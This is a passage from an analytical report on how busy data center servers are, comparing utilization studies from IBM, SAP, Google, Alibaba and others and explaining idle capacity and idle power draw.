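Other explanations are possible. The two groups probably ran different programs, and the study does not follow the same program from a physical server to a virtual one. Virtual machines also tend to have fewer processors. A program that needs 80 percent of one processor would put a physical server with eight processors at 10 percent utilization and a virtual machine with two processors at 40 percent, even though it does the same work on both.

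#### 90,000 virtual machines in 2012

*Virtualization in the Private Cloud* (Birke, Podzimek and colleagues, 2016) is a later, much larger study involving two of the same IBM researchers. It examined about 90,000 virtual machines on some 8,000 hosts, which a major service provider ran for more than 300 corporate customers. Hosts in a private cloud are reserved for particular organizations, and 96.5 percent of these hosts served a single customer. The readings are older than the paper, from September 1 to 19, 2012.

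Hosts had an average of 10.8 virtual machines, but a tenth of hosts had only one. CPU utilization was about 6 percent for the 78 percent of virtual machines that stayed on one host, and about 9 percent for those that moved most often. The researchers report host utilization only in charts, where it rises almost in proportion to the number of virtual machines.

The other numbers allow a rough estimate. The average host had 1.56 virtual processors for every real one. If its virtual machines were 6 to 9 percent utilized, the host would be busy for about

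1.56 × 6% = 9.4% to 1.56 × 9% = 14% of the time.

The real average may well have been higher, because the researchers seem to plot medians in charts of this kind, and a minority of busy virtual machines would raise the mean without moving the median much. Still, a great many virtual machines would have to be busy to bring the average host to 40 or 50 percent utilization. About 35 percent of hosts had fewer virtual processors than real ones, so part of their hardware would have stayed idle even if every virtual machine had been running at full speed.

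#### Banks and insurers at Bitbrains

*Statistical Characterization of Business-Critical Workloads Hosted in Cloud Datacenters* (Shen, van Beek and Iosup, Delft University of Technology, 2014) found similarly low usage at Bitbrains, a Dutch hosting company whose customers included the bank ING and the insurer Aegon. The study covers 1,750 randomly chosen virtual machines, with readings every five minutes. The researchers date the data to August and September 2013, but they also describe one of the two sets of readings as three months long.

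About 80 percent of the virtual machines used less than 10 percent of the processing capacity their owners had requested. Fewer than 5 percent used more than half of it. About half the virtual machines never went above 20 percent of their allotted capacity, while some 30 percent went above 70 percent at least once.

Average utilization is noticeably higher when weighted by capacity. Shen and colleagues report that virtual machines had an average of 8.9 gigahertz of requested capacity and used 1.4 gigahertz, or about 16 percent. Median use was 0.08 gigahertz. A small number of virtual machines, likely the ones running financial simulations, accounted for most of the work.

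Virtual machines at Bitbrains used on average 0.6 of the 10.7 gigabytes of memory they had requested, while memory use on IBM's servers was 77.93 percent. Much of the gap must come from different definitions, because Bitbrains' monitoring tools counted only memory in active use, whereas IBM's figure included the cache. Judging whether a server has room for another program therefore requires knowing which kind of memory figure is reported.

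#### Readings from the hosts themselves

*A Data-driven Analysis of a Cloud Data Center*, by Ilager, Toosi and colleagues, provides the host averages that the larger studies lack. They recorded data from 144 physical hosts every ten minutes in the University of Melbourne's research cloud, which had about 1,300 virtual machines. In one cluster, 80 hosts averaged 10.35 percent CPU utilization over nine months. In the other, 64 hosts averaged 22.29 percent over about five months. The average for all 144 hosts, counting each one equally, is 15.7 percent.

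These hosts served researchers, who may start a virtual machine for one experiment and leave it idle for weeks, so a company's hosts could well be busier. But the data show that a fully virtualized data center can have the same utilization as IBM's mixed fleet a decade or so earlier. In the less busy cluster, virtual machines were assigned an average of 56 of each host's 128 processor cores, so utilization would have been only 44 percent even if those cores had always been busy. The virtual machines used about a quarter of the processor time available to them, which brought average utilization down to 10 percent.

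Virtualization probably raised average utilization, since each of those nearly idle virtual machines would often have needed its own physical server otherwise. But the gain seems to have been much smaller than you would expect from the number of virtual machines per host. The Uptime Institute's estimate of 20 to 30 percent for companies that had virtualized, which Spellmann gave in 2012, is plausible for a well-run fleet. The measured data give little support for a general average above that range.

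### SAP's cloud in 2024

The most recent large set of readings from business servers comes from SAP, a German business software company. In *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset*, Uhlig, Braun and Wählisch (2025) analyzed 30 days of data, which they date from July 31, 2024, on about 1,800 hosts and 48,000 virtual machines in one region. Monitoring software took readings every 30 to 300 seconds. SAP uses this infrastructure for its own business units and outside partners, so it lies somewhere between an enterprise data center and a commercial cloud.

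Uhlig and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the virtual machines used less than 70 percent of their assigned CPU capacity, the threshold below which they classify a virtual machine as underutilized. This result is consistent with very different averages. If four fifths of the virtual machines ran at 5 percent and the rest at 75 percent, the average would be 19 percent. If the first group ran at 65 percent instead, the average would be 67 percent. The researchers write that most virtual machines consumed "only a fraction" of their CPU allotment, which makes a lower average more likely, but they give no average for the virtual machines or the hosts. They have released the data, so others could calculate one.

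The hosts were very unevenly loaded. On the same day, some had less than 20 percent of their CPU capacity free while others had 90 percent or more free, and many stayed at roughly the same level all month. The researchers suggest that the data center may have more hardware than it needs, but they warn that some of the idle capacity is deliberate, for instance to take over when other machines fail.

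Some hosts were short of processor time while others were nearly idle. The researchers measured contention, the share of time that a virtual processor had work to do but was waiting for a real one. Across all the hosts, average contention stayed below 5 percent each day, and so did the 95th percentile. But the worst hosts often reached 10 to 30 percent, and several exceeded 40 percent. So a low average for the region would not mean that every host had room for another program.

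SAP's fleet also shows why the number of virtual machines per host is a poor measure of progress. Across all its regions, SAP had more than 200,000 virtual machines on over 6,000 hosts, or about 33 per host, roughly three times as many as in the 2012 private cloud. But SAP's hosts had about 96 processor cores each, while those in the earlier study had about 15 processors each, counting every hardware thread as a processor. SAP therefore had at least six times as many processors per host to keep busy, with only about three times as many virtual machines.

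### Published traces from hyperscale operators

A few of the largest operators have published traces, which are detailed records of their machines' activity over a period. *Scalable Infrastructure for Workload Characterization of Cluster Traces* (2022) examines one that appears to be Google's. Average CPU use in that trace was roughly 60 percent of total capacity on the busiest day, and memory use reached about 70 percent on its own busiest day.

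Utilization was lower in a cluster where Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, ran customer-facing services and batch jobs on the same machines. *Characterizing Co-located Datacenter Workloads* (2018), which covers 12 hours of data, reports that the cluster spent over 80 percent of its time at 10 to 30 percent CPU utilization. It also reports 40 to 50 percent utilization for the first four hours, a third of the period, so the two statements cannot both be true of the cluster as a whole. One of them may describe individual machines.

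The Google trace supports the usual view that hyperscale operators can keep their machines busier than enterprises do. But Alibaba's readings overlap with those from IBM and Melbourne, so an operator's size alone does not guarantee high utilization.

### The measurements compared

The table covers all these studies. Their results are not directly comparable, because some report a percentage of a virtual machine's allotment and others report a percentage of a physical server's time.

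| Study | Sample | Period of data | What the percentage describes | CPU result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrzejak and colleagues | About 1,000 servers, six data centers | September–October 2001 | Physical servers, 5-minute readings | 80th percentile usually 15–35%; in one data center, half the servers below 10% |
| Barroso and Hölzle | More than 5,000 Google servers | Six months, published 2007 | Physical servers, share of time at each level | Mostly 10–50% |
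| Birke and colleagues | Several thousand corporate servers | June 2009–May 2011 | Physical and virtual servers, averages of 15-minute readings | Mean 17.76% |
| Birke, Podzimek and colleagues | About 90,000 virtual machines, 8,000 hosts | September 1–19, 2012 | Virtual machines, 15-minute readings | About 6–9%, depending on how often they moved |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,750 virtual machines at Bitbrains | August–September 2013 | Share of requested capacity, 5-minute readings | About 80% of virtual machines below 10%; about 16% of capacity used |
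| Ilager and colleagues | 144 university hosts | About nine months and five months | Physical hosts, 10-minute readings | Means 10.35% and 22.29% |
| Uhlig and colleagues | About 1,800 hosts, 48,000 virtual machines at SAP | 30 days in 2024 | Virtual machines and hosts, 30- to 300-second readings | Over 80% of virtual machines below 70%; no average |
| *Characterizing Co-located Datacenter Workloads* | One Alibaba cluster | 12 hours, published 2018 | Cluster of physical machines | 10–30% for over 80% of the time |
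| *Scalable Infrastructure for Workload Characterization of Cluster Traces* | One cluster, apparently Google's | Trace of at least nine days, published 2022 | Share of total cluster capacity, daily averages | About 60% on the busiest day |

### Is there a current figure?

There is no known public measurement of average CPU utilization across many companies' data centers for 2025 or 2026. Monitoring software vendors probably have enough data to calculate one, but the best public average for corporate servers is still IBM's, which uses data ending in May 2011.

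Researchers still rely on old traces for utilization data. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) combines new power readings from the Ohio Supercomputer Center with CPU readings that Alibaba released in 2018, which cover 3,989 servers over eight days. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that estimates of server utilization vary widely between sources and years. Its lowest scenario assumes that a facility draws 48 percent of its rated power on average. That figure includes power for cooling and is not a measure of CPU utilization.

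Regulation has not filled this gap in the data. Rahkonen (2026) of the Uptime Institute reports that many companies are reluctant to share the capacity and network data that European Union rules require. Colocation providers need that data to calculate how much of their customers' IT power capacity is in use. Companies that hesitate to share it are unlikely to volunteer CPU readings for each server.

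IBM's average may no longer hold, partly because much of the work has moved out of company-owned data centers. Dubie reports in Network World that, in Uptime's 2026 survey of more than 1,600 participants, these data centers handle 44 percent of enterprise IT workloads and outside providers handle 46 percent. This is the first time in the survey's history that outside providers have had the larger share. The programs that stayed may be busier or quieter than the ones that left. Newer servers also have many more cores, so the same program uses a smaller percentage of the machine.

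#### Have AI agents made ordinary servers busier?

AI agents could push utilization up. Large language models run mainly on graphics processors, but agents also open files, run code and operate web browsers, which requires ordinary CPUs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, attributes the rise in CPU demand to this kind of work.

*云端Agent兴起或将催生Agentic CPU新品类* (2026), a September article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the chipmaker AMD raised its forecast for the 2030 server CPU market from $120 billion to $220 billion within two months, and that Intel's chief executive said the company could supply only half its customers. *Agent改写算力账本，CPU不再是AI服务器的配角？*, a November article on another Chinese site, 钛媒体, cites the research firm TrendForce's forecast that server CPU shipments will grow by 31 percent in 2026.

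But these numbers measure how much processing capacity people are buying, not how busy it is. Suppose a company's servers average 15 percent utilization. If its workload grows by 20 percent and its capacity by 30 percent, average utilization falls to 13.8 percent. Utilization can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when sales are strong.

Much of the new load also runs outside enterprise data centers. 虎嗅网 reports that cloud agents commonly use either a temporary isolated environment for each task or a lasting virtual computer for each user. In both cases the agent runs in a cloud provider's data center, not on the customer's own server. *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas found bottlenecks between CPUs and graphics processors when AI systems carry out multi-step tasks. This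 shows that CPUs can slow down a specialized AI server, but it is little evidence about ordinary enterprise servers, such as those that run payroll.

Ordinary company servers may still be getting some of the load from agents. An agent in the cloud might query a customer database thousands of times a day, and some companies run agents on their own virtual machines. Comparing readings from before and after companies adopted agents could show how much load they add. SAP's readings, the latest large set from business servers, date from 2024, before the surge in CPU demand began.

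## Why do careful operators leave most of the capacity idle?

A server's owner has to buy enough capacity for its busiest moments, keep response times short, prepare for breakdowns and fit programs into memory. Each of these leaves processors idle, and the effects multiply, so a carefully run server can average 10 percent utilization or less. But not all idle capacity is necessary. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber, the ride-hailing company, kept half its fleet in reserve for years and then eliminated about a million of its four million processor cores.

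### Buying for the peak

Peak provisioning means buying enough capacity for the busiest expected moment. Suppose a service's peak load is five times its average, and the company adds a 25 percent margin in case its forecast is too low. Average utilization will then be

1 ÷ (5 × 1.25) = 16%.

*A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust et al., 2010) reports that peak load for many services is 2 to 10 times the average, and describes this as consistent with average utilization of 5 to 20 percent. But capacity that exactly matched the peak would give average utilization of 10 to 50 percent, which only partly overlaps that range. Even a service with a tenfold peak would average 5 percent only if it had twice the capacity its peak requires.

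Daily cycles explain only part of the gap. In an example from the same article, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average, so a company that owns 500 has an average utilization of 60 percent. Rarer events, such as a retailer's December or a payroll system's month-end, raise the peak further above the average. Servers can take weeks to obtain and install, so the company has to own the capacity before the event.

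Companies also buy ahead of growth. According to Andrzejak and colleagues, they typically plan for peak loads several years ahead. If load grows by 20 percent a year and a company buys for the peak it expects in three years, the service in the first example starts at about 9 percent utilization and reaches 16 percent only after three years.

Buying too little capacity can cost more than buying too much, because customers who get poor service may not come back. Demand can also exceed any forecast. Armbrust and colleagues cite Animoto, a web service that went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days after it became available through Facebook. But they point out that sudden surges are highly unlikely in an enterprise data center whose applications change only with plenty of notice. A bank's internal accounting system therefore needs a much smaller margin than a new website does.

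### Keeping the line short

A request that arrives while the processor is busy has to wait. The simplest model of this, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, gives the average response time, including the wait, as

response time = service time ÷ (1 − utilization).

Average response time doubles each time the idle share of a server's capacity halves. A request that needs 10 milliseconds of processor time takes about 11 milliseconds on average at 10 percent utilization, 20 at 50 percent and 100 at 90 percent.

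The model assumes one processor, one line of unlimited length, and requests that arrive randomly and independently. Service times follow an exponential distribution, so most requests are short and a few are very long. The average load must stay constant long enough for the line to settle into a steady pattern.

Poole, in *Queues and You*, a set of slides for engineers, gives a more general formula that shows how much depends on irregularity:

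waiting time = service time × [utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)] × [(*a*² + *s*²) ÷ 2].

Here *a* is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, and *s* is that of the service times. Both are 1 in the simplest model. If both are 0, requests arrive at even intervals and take equal time to process, so none has to wait, however busy the processor is. If both are 2, the wait is four times as long as in the simplest model.

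Waiting time rises more slowly with utilization when a server has many cores, because a request waits only if all of them are busy. The table compares one core with 16 cores that share a single queue, using Poole's approximate formula for the 16 cores.

| Utilization | One core, average | One core, 95th percentile | 16 cores, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 service times | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 1.0 |
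| 75% | 4 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 1.4 |

Gunther (2009), in *Queues, Schedulers and the Multicore Wall*, objects to the rule that no resource should be more than 75 percent busy, because with 64 processors sharing one queue, response time stays almost flat up to about 95 percent utilization and then rises very suddenly. Gunther would check response times when utilization stays above 75 percent. Poole recommends staying below 80 percent, or below 50 percent for services that are very sensitive to delay.

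Delay is therefore a poor reason to leave a server at 10 percent utilization, though it is a good reason not to run one at 90. Even on a single core, going from 10 to 30 percent utilization raises the average response time only from 1.1 to 1.4 service times. The relevant figure is utilization at the busiest moments, which may last less than a second.

Dehigama, Jesalpura and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations*, measured how brief changes in load affect response times. In an hour of request data from Twitter, the per-minute average request rate stayed within 7.2 percent of the mean, but the per-second rate differed from it by as much as 50 percent. They ran ten minutes of this load on a small online service in Amazon's cloud, with a target of finishing each request within ten times its processing time on an idle copy of the program.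 With eleven copies, enough to handle the average load, CPU utilization was 90 percent and 40 percent of requests missed the target. With sixteen copies, almost none missed it, but utilization fell to 60 percent.

The Twitter data recorded only the number of requests in each second, so the researchers had to simulate when requests arrived within each second. Still, a load that looked steady when measured by the minute needed 45 percent more capacity than one would estimate from its average.

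Dehigama and colleagues also built a system that keeps virtual machines at 76 to 86 percent utilization. It forwards any request that would miss its deadline to a "serverless" service, in which a cloud provider runs the program on demand and charges per use. This moves the idle capacity to the cloud provider. *The Case for Time-Shared Computing Resources* (2025) similarly notes that providers have to keep a pool of idle servers ready for virtual machines that customers expect to start quickly.

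### Reserve for failures

Companies often run an important service on two machines that share the work. If one fails, the other has to carry both loads, so neither can safely go above 50 percent of its capacity. In practice the limit is lower, because requests would keep piling up if the remaining machine ran at 100 percent. If the company wants that machine to stay below 80 percent after a failure, each machine has to stay below 40 percent in normal use.

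Larger groups need proportionally less reserve. If *n* machines share the work evenly and any one of them may fail, the limit for each is

limit = highest acceptable utilization after the failure × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*.

With the same 80 percent ceiling, ten servers could each run at 72 percent. A small company with a pair of servers for each application has to leave far more of its capacity idle than a company that spreads its applications over ten servers.

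These limits apply at the busiest time of day, so the average is lower still. Take a service whose average load is 60 percent of its daily peak, as in the noon-and-midnight example. Suppose that it needs to stay at 60 percent utilization during the peak to absorb short bursts, as Dehigama's service did, and that the company keeps a full duplicate. Its average utilization is

60% × 60% × 50% = 18%.

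On ordinary days the duplicate could also handle the bursts, so the company needs both reserves only if it wants fast responses during a failure.

An unplanned program running in this reserve may do no visible harm for months. If two machines each run at 45 percent of capacity and a forgotten job uses another 15 percent of one of them, users will notice nothing. But if the other machine fails and its work moves over, the load on the remaining machine rises to 105 percent of its capacity.

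Uber kept a very large reserve of this kind. It divided its traffic between two regions, each with enough capacity for all of it, and CPU utilization averaged about 20 percent. The second set of machines was justified by failures that affected most cities at busy times. Bansal and colleagues examined several years of records and found that such failures totaled less than 20 hours a year on average.

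Uber had given the same protection to every service, including test versions and tools for employees. Under the new design, less important services run in the capacity reserved for critical ones. If a region fails at a busy time, Uber's software stops the less important services to make room. It restarts the more useful of these within an hour on machines that normally run batch jobs, or in rented cloud capacity if there aren't enough of those machines. Non-production services, such as staging copies used to test changes, stay off until the region recovers.

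Bansal and colleagues put the resulting utilization at about 30 percent, with capacity reduced from 2 times to 1.3 times what normal operation needs. Removing a million of four million cores would by itself raise utilization only from 20 to about 27 percent, so the higher figure may include parts of the plan that Uber had not yet completed. During a real failure that lasted 17 hours in January 2026, average utilization in the surviving region reached 50.2 percent, and Uber's core trip service remained 99.97 percent available.

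The savings took two years of work. Engineers had to fix more than 4,000 dependencies in which a critical service would have broken if a less important one had stopped. Uber could not rent the whole reserve when it needed it, because no large cloud provider would guarantee several hundred thousand cores within minutes. A company with a few hundred servers could rent its reserve much more easily, but it would have fewer engineers to prepare its programs for the move.

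### When memory runs out first

A host can run out of memory while its processors are mostly idle. Suppose a host has 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, and each virtual machine reserves 32 gigabytes and keeps half a core busy on average. Sixteen virtual machines take all the memory but use only 8 cores, or 12.5 percent of the processor time. The company cannot add a seventeenth without buying memory or shrinking the existing reservations.

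Uhlig and colleagues found that over 80 percent of SAP's virtual machines used less than 70 percent of their CPU, but only about 38 percent used less than 70 percent of their memory. Roughly half used more than 85 percent of their memory. SAP packs its largest business databases onto hosts according to memory, so it has to accept whatever CPU utilization results.

Uber's engineers calculated the same limit when they decided how much extra work to put on each host. Their hosts had 8 gigabytes of memory per core and their services needed 4. They were willing to assign 75 percent of the memory and 90 percent of the processor capacity, so the most they could promise to services was

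(8 ÷ 4) × (0.75 ÷ 0.90) = 1.67 times the number of physical cores.

They settled on 1.5. If the services had needed 8 gigabytes of memory per core, the result would have been 0.83, and they would have run out of memory before assigning every core once.

Memory is a much weaker barrier to a small program inside an existing virtual machine. The program needs no new reservation, only some room in the memory the virtual machine already has.

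### Why large clouds can run fuller

Combining many services lowers the ratio of peak to average load, because they rarely all peak together. Suppose each of 100 services uses one core on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 cores, and a company buys enough cores to cover three standard deviations above the average. A service on its own needs 5 cores, which gives 20 percent utilization. If the services vary independently, the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of their number. Together they use 100 cores on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3, so they need 140 cores, and utilization rises to 71 percent.

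The gain shrinks quickly if the loads are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of services, the same company would need 303 cores, and utilization would be 33 percent. Adding more services would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would need capacity equal to three times their average load. This favors large clouds, whose customers work in different industries and time zones, over a single company whose applications all get busy when the office opens or the accounts close.

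Andrzejak and colleagues tested pooling on readings from 46 servers in one of the six data centers they studied. They used an optimization program to pack the recorded loads onto as few processors as possible while keeping each processor at or below 50 percent utilization. On shared small servers, the peak number of processors needed fell by up to 53 percent. If work could also move between servers every few minutes, the average number needed fell by up to 79 percent. The company would benefit only if it switched off the freed machines or gave them other work.

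These figures are upper bounds because the program was given the whole load in advance and ignored the overhead of moving work, and the researchers capped readings at 50 percent. One of the four groups of servers gained much less than the others. But a 53 percent cut would roughly double utilization even with half of each processor's time left free. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* cites a later, more modest result, in which packing together virtual machines with different busy periods fitted up to 26 percent more of them on the same hardware.

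Pooling matters more as servers grow. *Affinity Tailor* (2026), a paper about Google's servers, reports that the number of logical cores per processor socket rose from 56 to 256 in eight years, while most applications did not grow as much. A program that keeps six cores busy would use 11 percent of the older processor and 2 percent of the newer one. Google therefore runs hundreds of workloads on the same server and often promises them more cores in total than the server has. Some applications still need spare capacity for failures and daily traffic peaks.

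Renting from a large cloud provider does not automatically make a company's machines busier. Dehigama and colleagues cite an industry report on thousands of production clusters at major cloud providers, in which average CPU utilization was only about 10 percent. The provider may be able to use some of that idle time for other customers, but the company still pays for capacity it does not use.

### How much of the slack is waste?

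Barroso and Hölzle argued that Google's usual server utilization of 10 to 50 percent resulted from sound design. Near full load, a small rise in traffic or a hardware fault could make a service miss its targets, and routine maintenance could disrupt it. Google also spread its data over many machines, so it could not easily switch some of them off at night.

NRDC thought companies could avoid much of their idle capacity. In its 2014 report, it described 20 to 30 percent average utilization as a realistic near-term goal, with progress toward 50 percent later. Raising utilization from the report's average of 16.6 percent to 25 percent would let companies do the same work on two thirds of the servers.

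NRDC and the Google engineers Barroso and Hölzle disagree less than it seems. NRDC's utilization goals fall within the range that Barroso and Hölzle defended, and the two engineers also wrote that long periods of complete idleness would waste a great deal of capital. Their argument is a good defense of a server that averages 20 percent utilization and reaches 60 percent at busy times, but not of one that never goes above 5 percent and has no failover duty.

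NRDC's near-term goal looks reasonable for organizations that can pool their work. The HP study found room for about that much improvement, and Uber achieved most of that improvement starting from higher utilization. Averaging 50 percent is much harder. A company that splits its work evenly between two sites could not average 50 percent and still keep running if it lost one site at a busy time, unless it could shut down less important work or rent capacity quickly.

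Uhlig and colleagues warn that SAP's many lightly used hosts "might be misleading" as evidence of overprovisioning. SAP keeps spare capacity for growth as well as failover, and it deliberately packs some hosts tightly, which leaves others emptier. But Uhlig and colleagues also conclude that SAP's users request far more CPU capacity than they need. SAP therefore seems to have both a deliberate reserve and ordinary waste, and an operator cannot tell them apart from CPU readings alone. The operator also has to know which emergency each idle server is for and how much capacity that emergency would take.

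## How much power does a mostly idle server draw?

In 2007, an efficient server doing almost nothing drew about half as much power as it did at full load. The best machines in manufacturers' tests now draw less than a fifth, but other servers measured recently still draw more than half. Since most company servers usually run at very low utilization, idle draw can account for most of the electricity they use.

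Barroso and Hölzle made the half-of-peak figure well known in a 2007 article. They argued that designers should aim for energy proportionality, meaning that a machine's power draw rises and falls in proportion to the work it does. A perfectly proportional server would draw nothing when idle and 10 percent of its peak power at 10 percent utilization. A simpler measure is the dynamic power range, the gap between idle and peak power as a share of peak power. A server that draws 200 watts when idle and 400 at full load has a dynamic power range of 50 percent.

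### The linear model

Much of the evidence came from another Google study of the same year. Fan, Weber and Barroso, in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, ran test programs at various loads on each type of server and compared total power with CPU utilization. A straight line fitted reasonably well:

power = idle power + (peak power − idle power) × utilization.

In the five server configurations they charted, idle power was generally never below half of peak.

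A slightly curved formula fitted better. It replaces utilization, *u*, with 2*u* − *u*^1.4, which raises the estimate for a server at 10 percent utilization from 55 to 58 percent of peak power. Fan and colleagues checked their estimates against power readings for groups of a few hundred servers. The error was below 1 percent once they had subtracted a fixed amount for network switches and other equipment. They were surprised that CPU utilization alone was enough to estimate power this accurately. Their explanation was that processors and memory cause most of the variation in a server's power, while the other parts either vary little or vary along with the processor.

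The line is less reliable for a single machine. *A Measurement-based Analysis of the Energy Consumption of Data Center Servers* (Arjona, Chatzipapas and colleagues, 2014) tested three servers and found that at a fixed clock speed, power rises fastest at low loads and then levels off. It also found that a large part of a server's total power draw comes from just being switched on.

The linear model shows how much efficiency a server loses at low load. Its efficiency, compared with its efficiency at full load, is

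relative efficiency = utilization ÷ (power ÷ peak power).

At 30 percent utilization, a server that idles at half of its peak power draws 65 percent of peak, so it is 46 percent as efficient as it is at full load (0.30 ÷ 0.65). A server that idles at 10 percent of peak, a dynamic power range of 90 percent, would draw 37 percent and be 81 percent as efficient. Both results agree with Barroso and Hölzle's published curves, in which the first server runs at less than half its best efficiency at 20 to 30 percent utilization, and the second runs at more than 80 percent of its best at 30 percent utilization and above.

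A newer server falls between the two. The last column of this table comes from a 2024 benchmark result reproduced in *Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025), a report for a group of governments that cooperate on energy efficiency.

| Utilization | Idle at 50% of peak | Idle at 10% of peak | A server tested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 48% |
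| 30% | 46% | 81% | 63% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 85% |

The 2024 server drew about a third of its full-load power at 10 percent load.

Fan and colleagues also estimated the power draw of an entire Google data center over six months. It stayed between 52 and 72 percent of the machines' combined peak and averaged 59.5 percent. If the servers idled at half of peak power, that average corresponds to a utilization of about 19 percent by the straight line, or 12 percent by the curve. With idle power set to 10 percent of peak and everything else unchanged, they estimated that the data center would have used less than half as much energy, and that three groups of busier, well-tuned servers would have used 35 to 40 percent less.

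### Ten servers or two

Suppose a company has ten identical servers that each draw 200 watts when idle and 400 at peak, and each is 10 percent utilized. By the linear model, each draws 220 watts, so together they draw 2,200 watts, of which 2,000 is idle power. The company could move all the work onto two servers and turn off the other eight. Those two would each be 50 percent utilized and draw 300 watts, or 600 together, which saves 1,600 watts, or 73 percent. At the price of $0.80 per watt per year that Fan and colleagues gave for US electricity in 2007, the company would save $1,280 a year before cooling.

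All of the saving comes from switching off the other eight servers. If they stayed on but idle, they would draw 1,600 watts and the total would be 2,200 again. Under the linear model, moving work between identical servers doesn't change their combined power draw as long as they all stay on.

Tolia, Wang and colleagues, in *Delivering Energy Proportionality with Non Energy-Proportional Systems*, measured the power draw of 16 servers hosting 64 virtual machines in a shared enclosure at HP Labs. When idle with power-saving features disabled, the enclosure drew 3,406 watts, 71 percent of its draw at full load. Letting the processors slow down reduced this to 2,670 watts. When software also packed the virtual machines onto fewer servers and switched off the rest, the draw fell to 737 watts, or 15 percent of the full-load figure. At least one server had to stay on to hold the virtual machines,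 and much of the remaining draw came from the network switches, management modules and power supplies.

The virtual machines in this experiment were easy to pack together, however, because each had only 128 megabytes of memory. All 64 would have fit in the memory of a single server. A company whose virtual machines fill their memory, as many of SAP's do, would have to leave far more servers running, including some in reserve for failures.

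### Why the power stays on

In 2007, the processor's power use already followed its workload more closely than that of any other part of a server. According to Barroso and Hölzle, a server processor could drop below a third of its peak power at very low activity, a dynamic range of more than 70 percent. The range was less than 50 percent for memory, 25 percent for disk drives, which have to keep spinning even when no one is reading from them, and 15 percent for network switches.

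Fan and colleagues' parts list for a typical server shows why better processors alone could not solve the problem. Its two processors had a combined maximum of 80 watts, out of 213 for all the parts. Expansion cards accounted for 50 watts, memory for 36, the motherboard for 25, the disk for 12 and the fan for 10. (The measured peak was much lower, at 145 watts, because the parts never all reach their maximum together.)

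Many companies also left power-saving features off. *Characteristics and Energy Use of Volume Servers in the United States* (Fuchs, Shehabi and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates the EPA gave Congress in 2007 that only about a tenth of ordinary servers had power management on. By the same estimates, an idle server drew 51 percent of its maximum power with power management on and 63 percent with it off.

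Sleep modes work well in laptops and phones, which may sit unused for minutes at a time. A server's idle periods are usually much shorter. A server that receives ten requests a second at random, each needing 10 milliseconds of processor time, is idle 90 percent of the time, but its idle periods average only a tenth of a second. Barroso and Hölzle note that reading from a disk that has stopped spinning takes about 1,000 times as long as a normal read, and that restarting the disk also uses a lot of energy. Stopping it is worthwhile only if nobody will need it for several minutes.

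Small background tasks also interrupt the quiet periods, so Barroso and Hölzle preferred power-saving modes in which a component keeps working at a lower speed. Processors had such modes, but memory and disks did not.

This argument is about large internet services, and it is weaker for some company servers. If a server only runs payroll overnight, its owner could shut it down every morning once someone has confirmed that nothing else depends on it.

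### What the benchmark record shows

The longest public record of idle power comes from SPECpower_ssj2008, a test from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. The test runs a Java program that imitates business transactions. It measures the highest rate the server can sustain, then lowers the load in steps of 10 percentage points and records the power at each step. In the last step, called "active idle", the server is ready for work but receives none.

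*16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 676 results for servers with one or two processor sockets. In 2006, the average server drew 70.1 percent of its full-load power when idle. That share fell to 15.7 percent in 2017 but had risen to 25.7 percent by 2024.

Full-load power also rose, from an average of 119 watts per socket in results up to 2010 to 303 watts in results since 2022. At a quarter of that full-load power, a recent server would draw about 76 watts per socket when idle, nearly two thirds of what an early server drew at full load.

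Tröpgen and colleagues could not establish why the idle share rose again. It rose among servers with Intel processors and fell slightly among those with AMD processors, though both makers had good and bad results. They suspect that parts shared by all the cores, such as caches and on-chip connections, now use more of the power. Operating systems may also contribute by running some background tasks separately on every logical core. With more cores, all of them are idle at the same time less often, so the whole chip has fewer chances to enter its deepest sleep state.

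The Uptime Institute describes the same reversal more strongly. In *Maximizing server efficiency is becoming more difficult*, Bizo (2024) wrote that idle power "has leapt" in servers released in the previous five years, compared with those of the 2010s.

Coroamă and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, that idle power in watts stayed fairly stable from 2015 to 2023 while the maximum power of single-processor servers nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. That would make idle power fall as a share of maximum power, which contradicts Tröpgen and colleagues. The choice of machines may explain the difference, since Coroamă and colleagues also used results from the Server Efficiency Rating Tool. In their data, the year a server was designed accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in idle power, so the model a company buys matters much more.

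The latest results are better than the 2024 average. SPEC (2026) lists four servers for the first quarter of 2026, which drew between 17 and 20 percent of their full-load power when idle. A single-processor Dell server in the results for the last quarter of 2025 (SPEC, 2025) drew 70 watts idle and 373 at full load, or 19 percent. Five results are too few to show that the trend has turned. A server with a low idle percentage can also still draw a lot of power. The 2026 server with the highest idle power, a Dell with 256 cores, drew 241 watts idle, compared with 145 watts at peak for Fan and colleagues' typical server.

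#### How far ordinary servers differ

Manufacturers choose which servers to submit to SPEC and how to equip them, so these results show what is possible more than what is usual. Fuchs and colleagues compared the idle power of two-processor servers from three sources, covering 2012 to 2016. The median was 54 watts in the SPEC results, 114 watts for models with the US government's ENERGY STAR label and 166 watts for servers on sale at a large online retailer. The retail figure is an estimate from each server's parts list, but a large gap makes sense because the SPEC servers typically had one drive and one power supply, while the ENERGY STAR models had about four drives, two power supplies and more than twice the memory.

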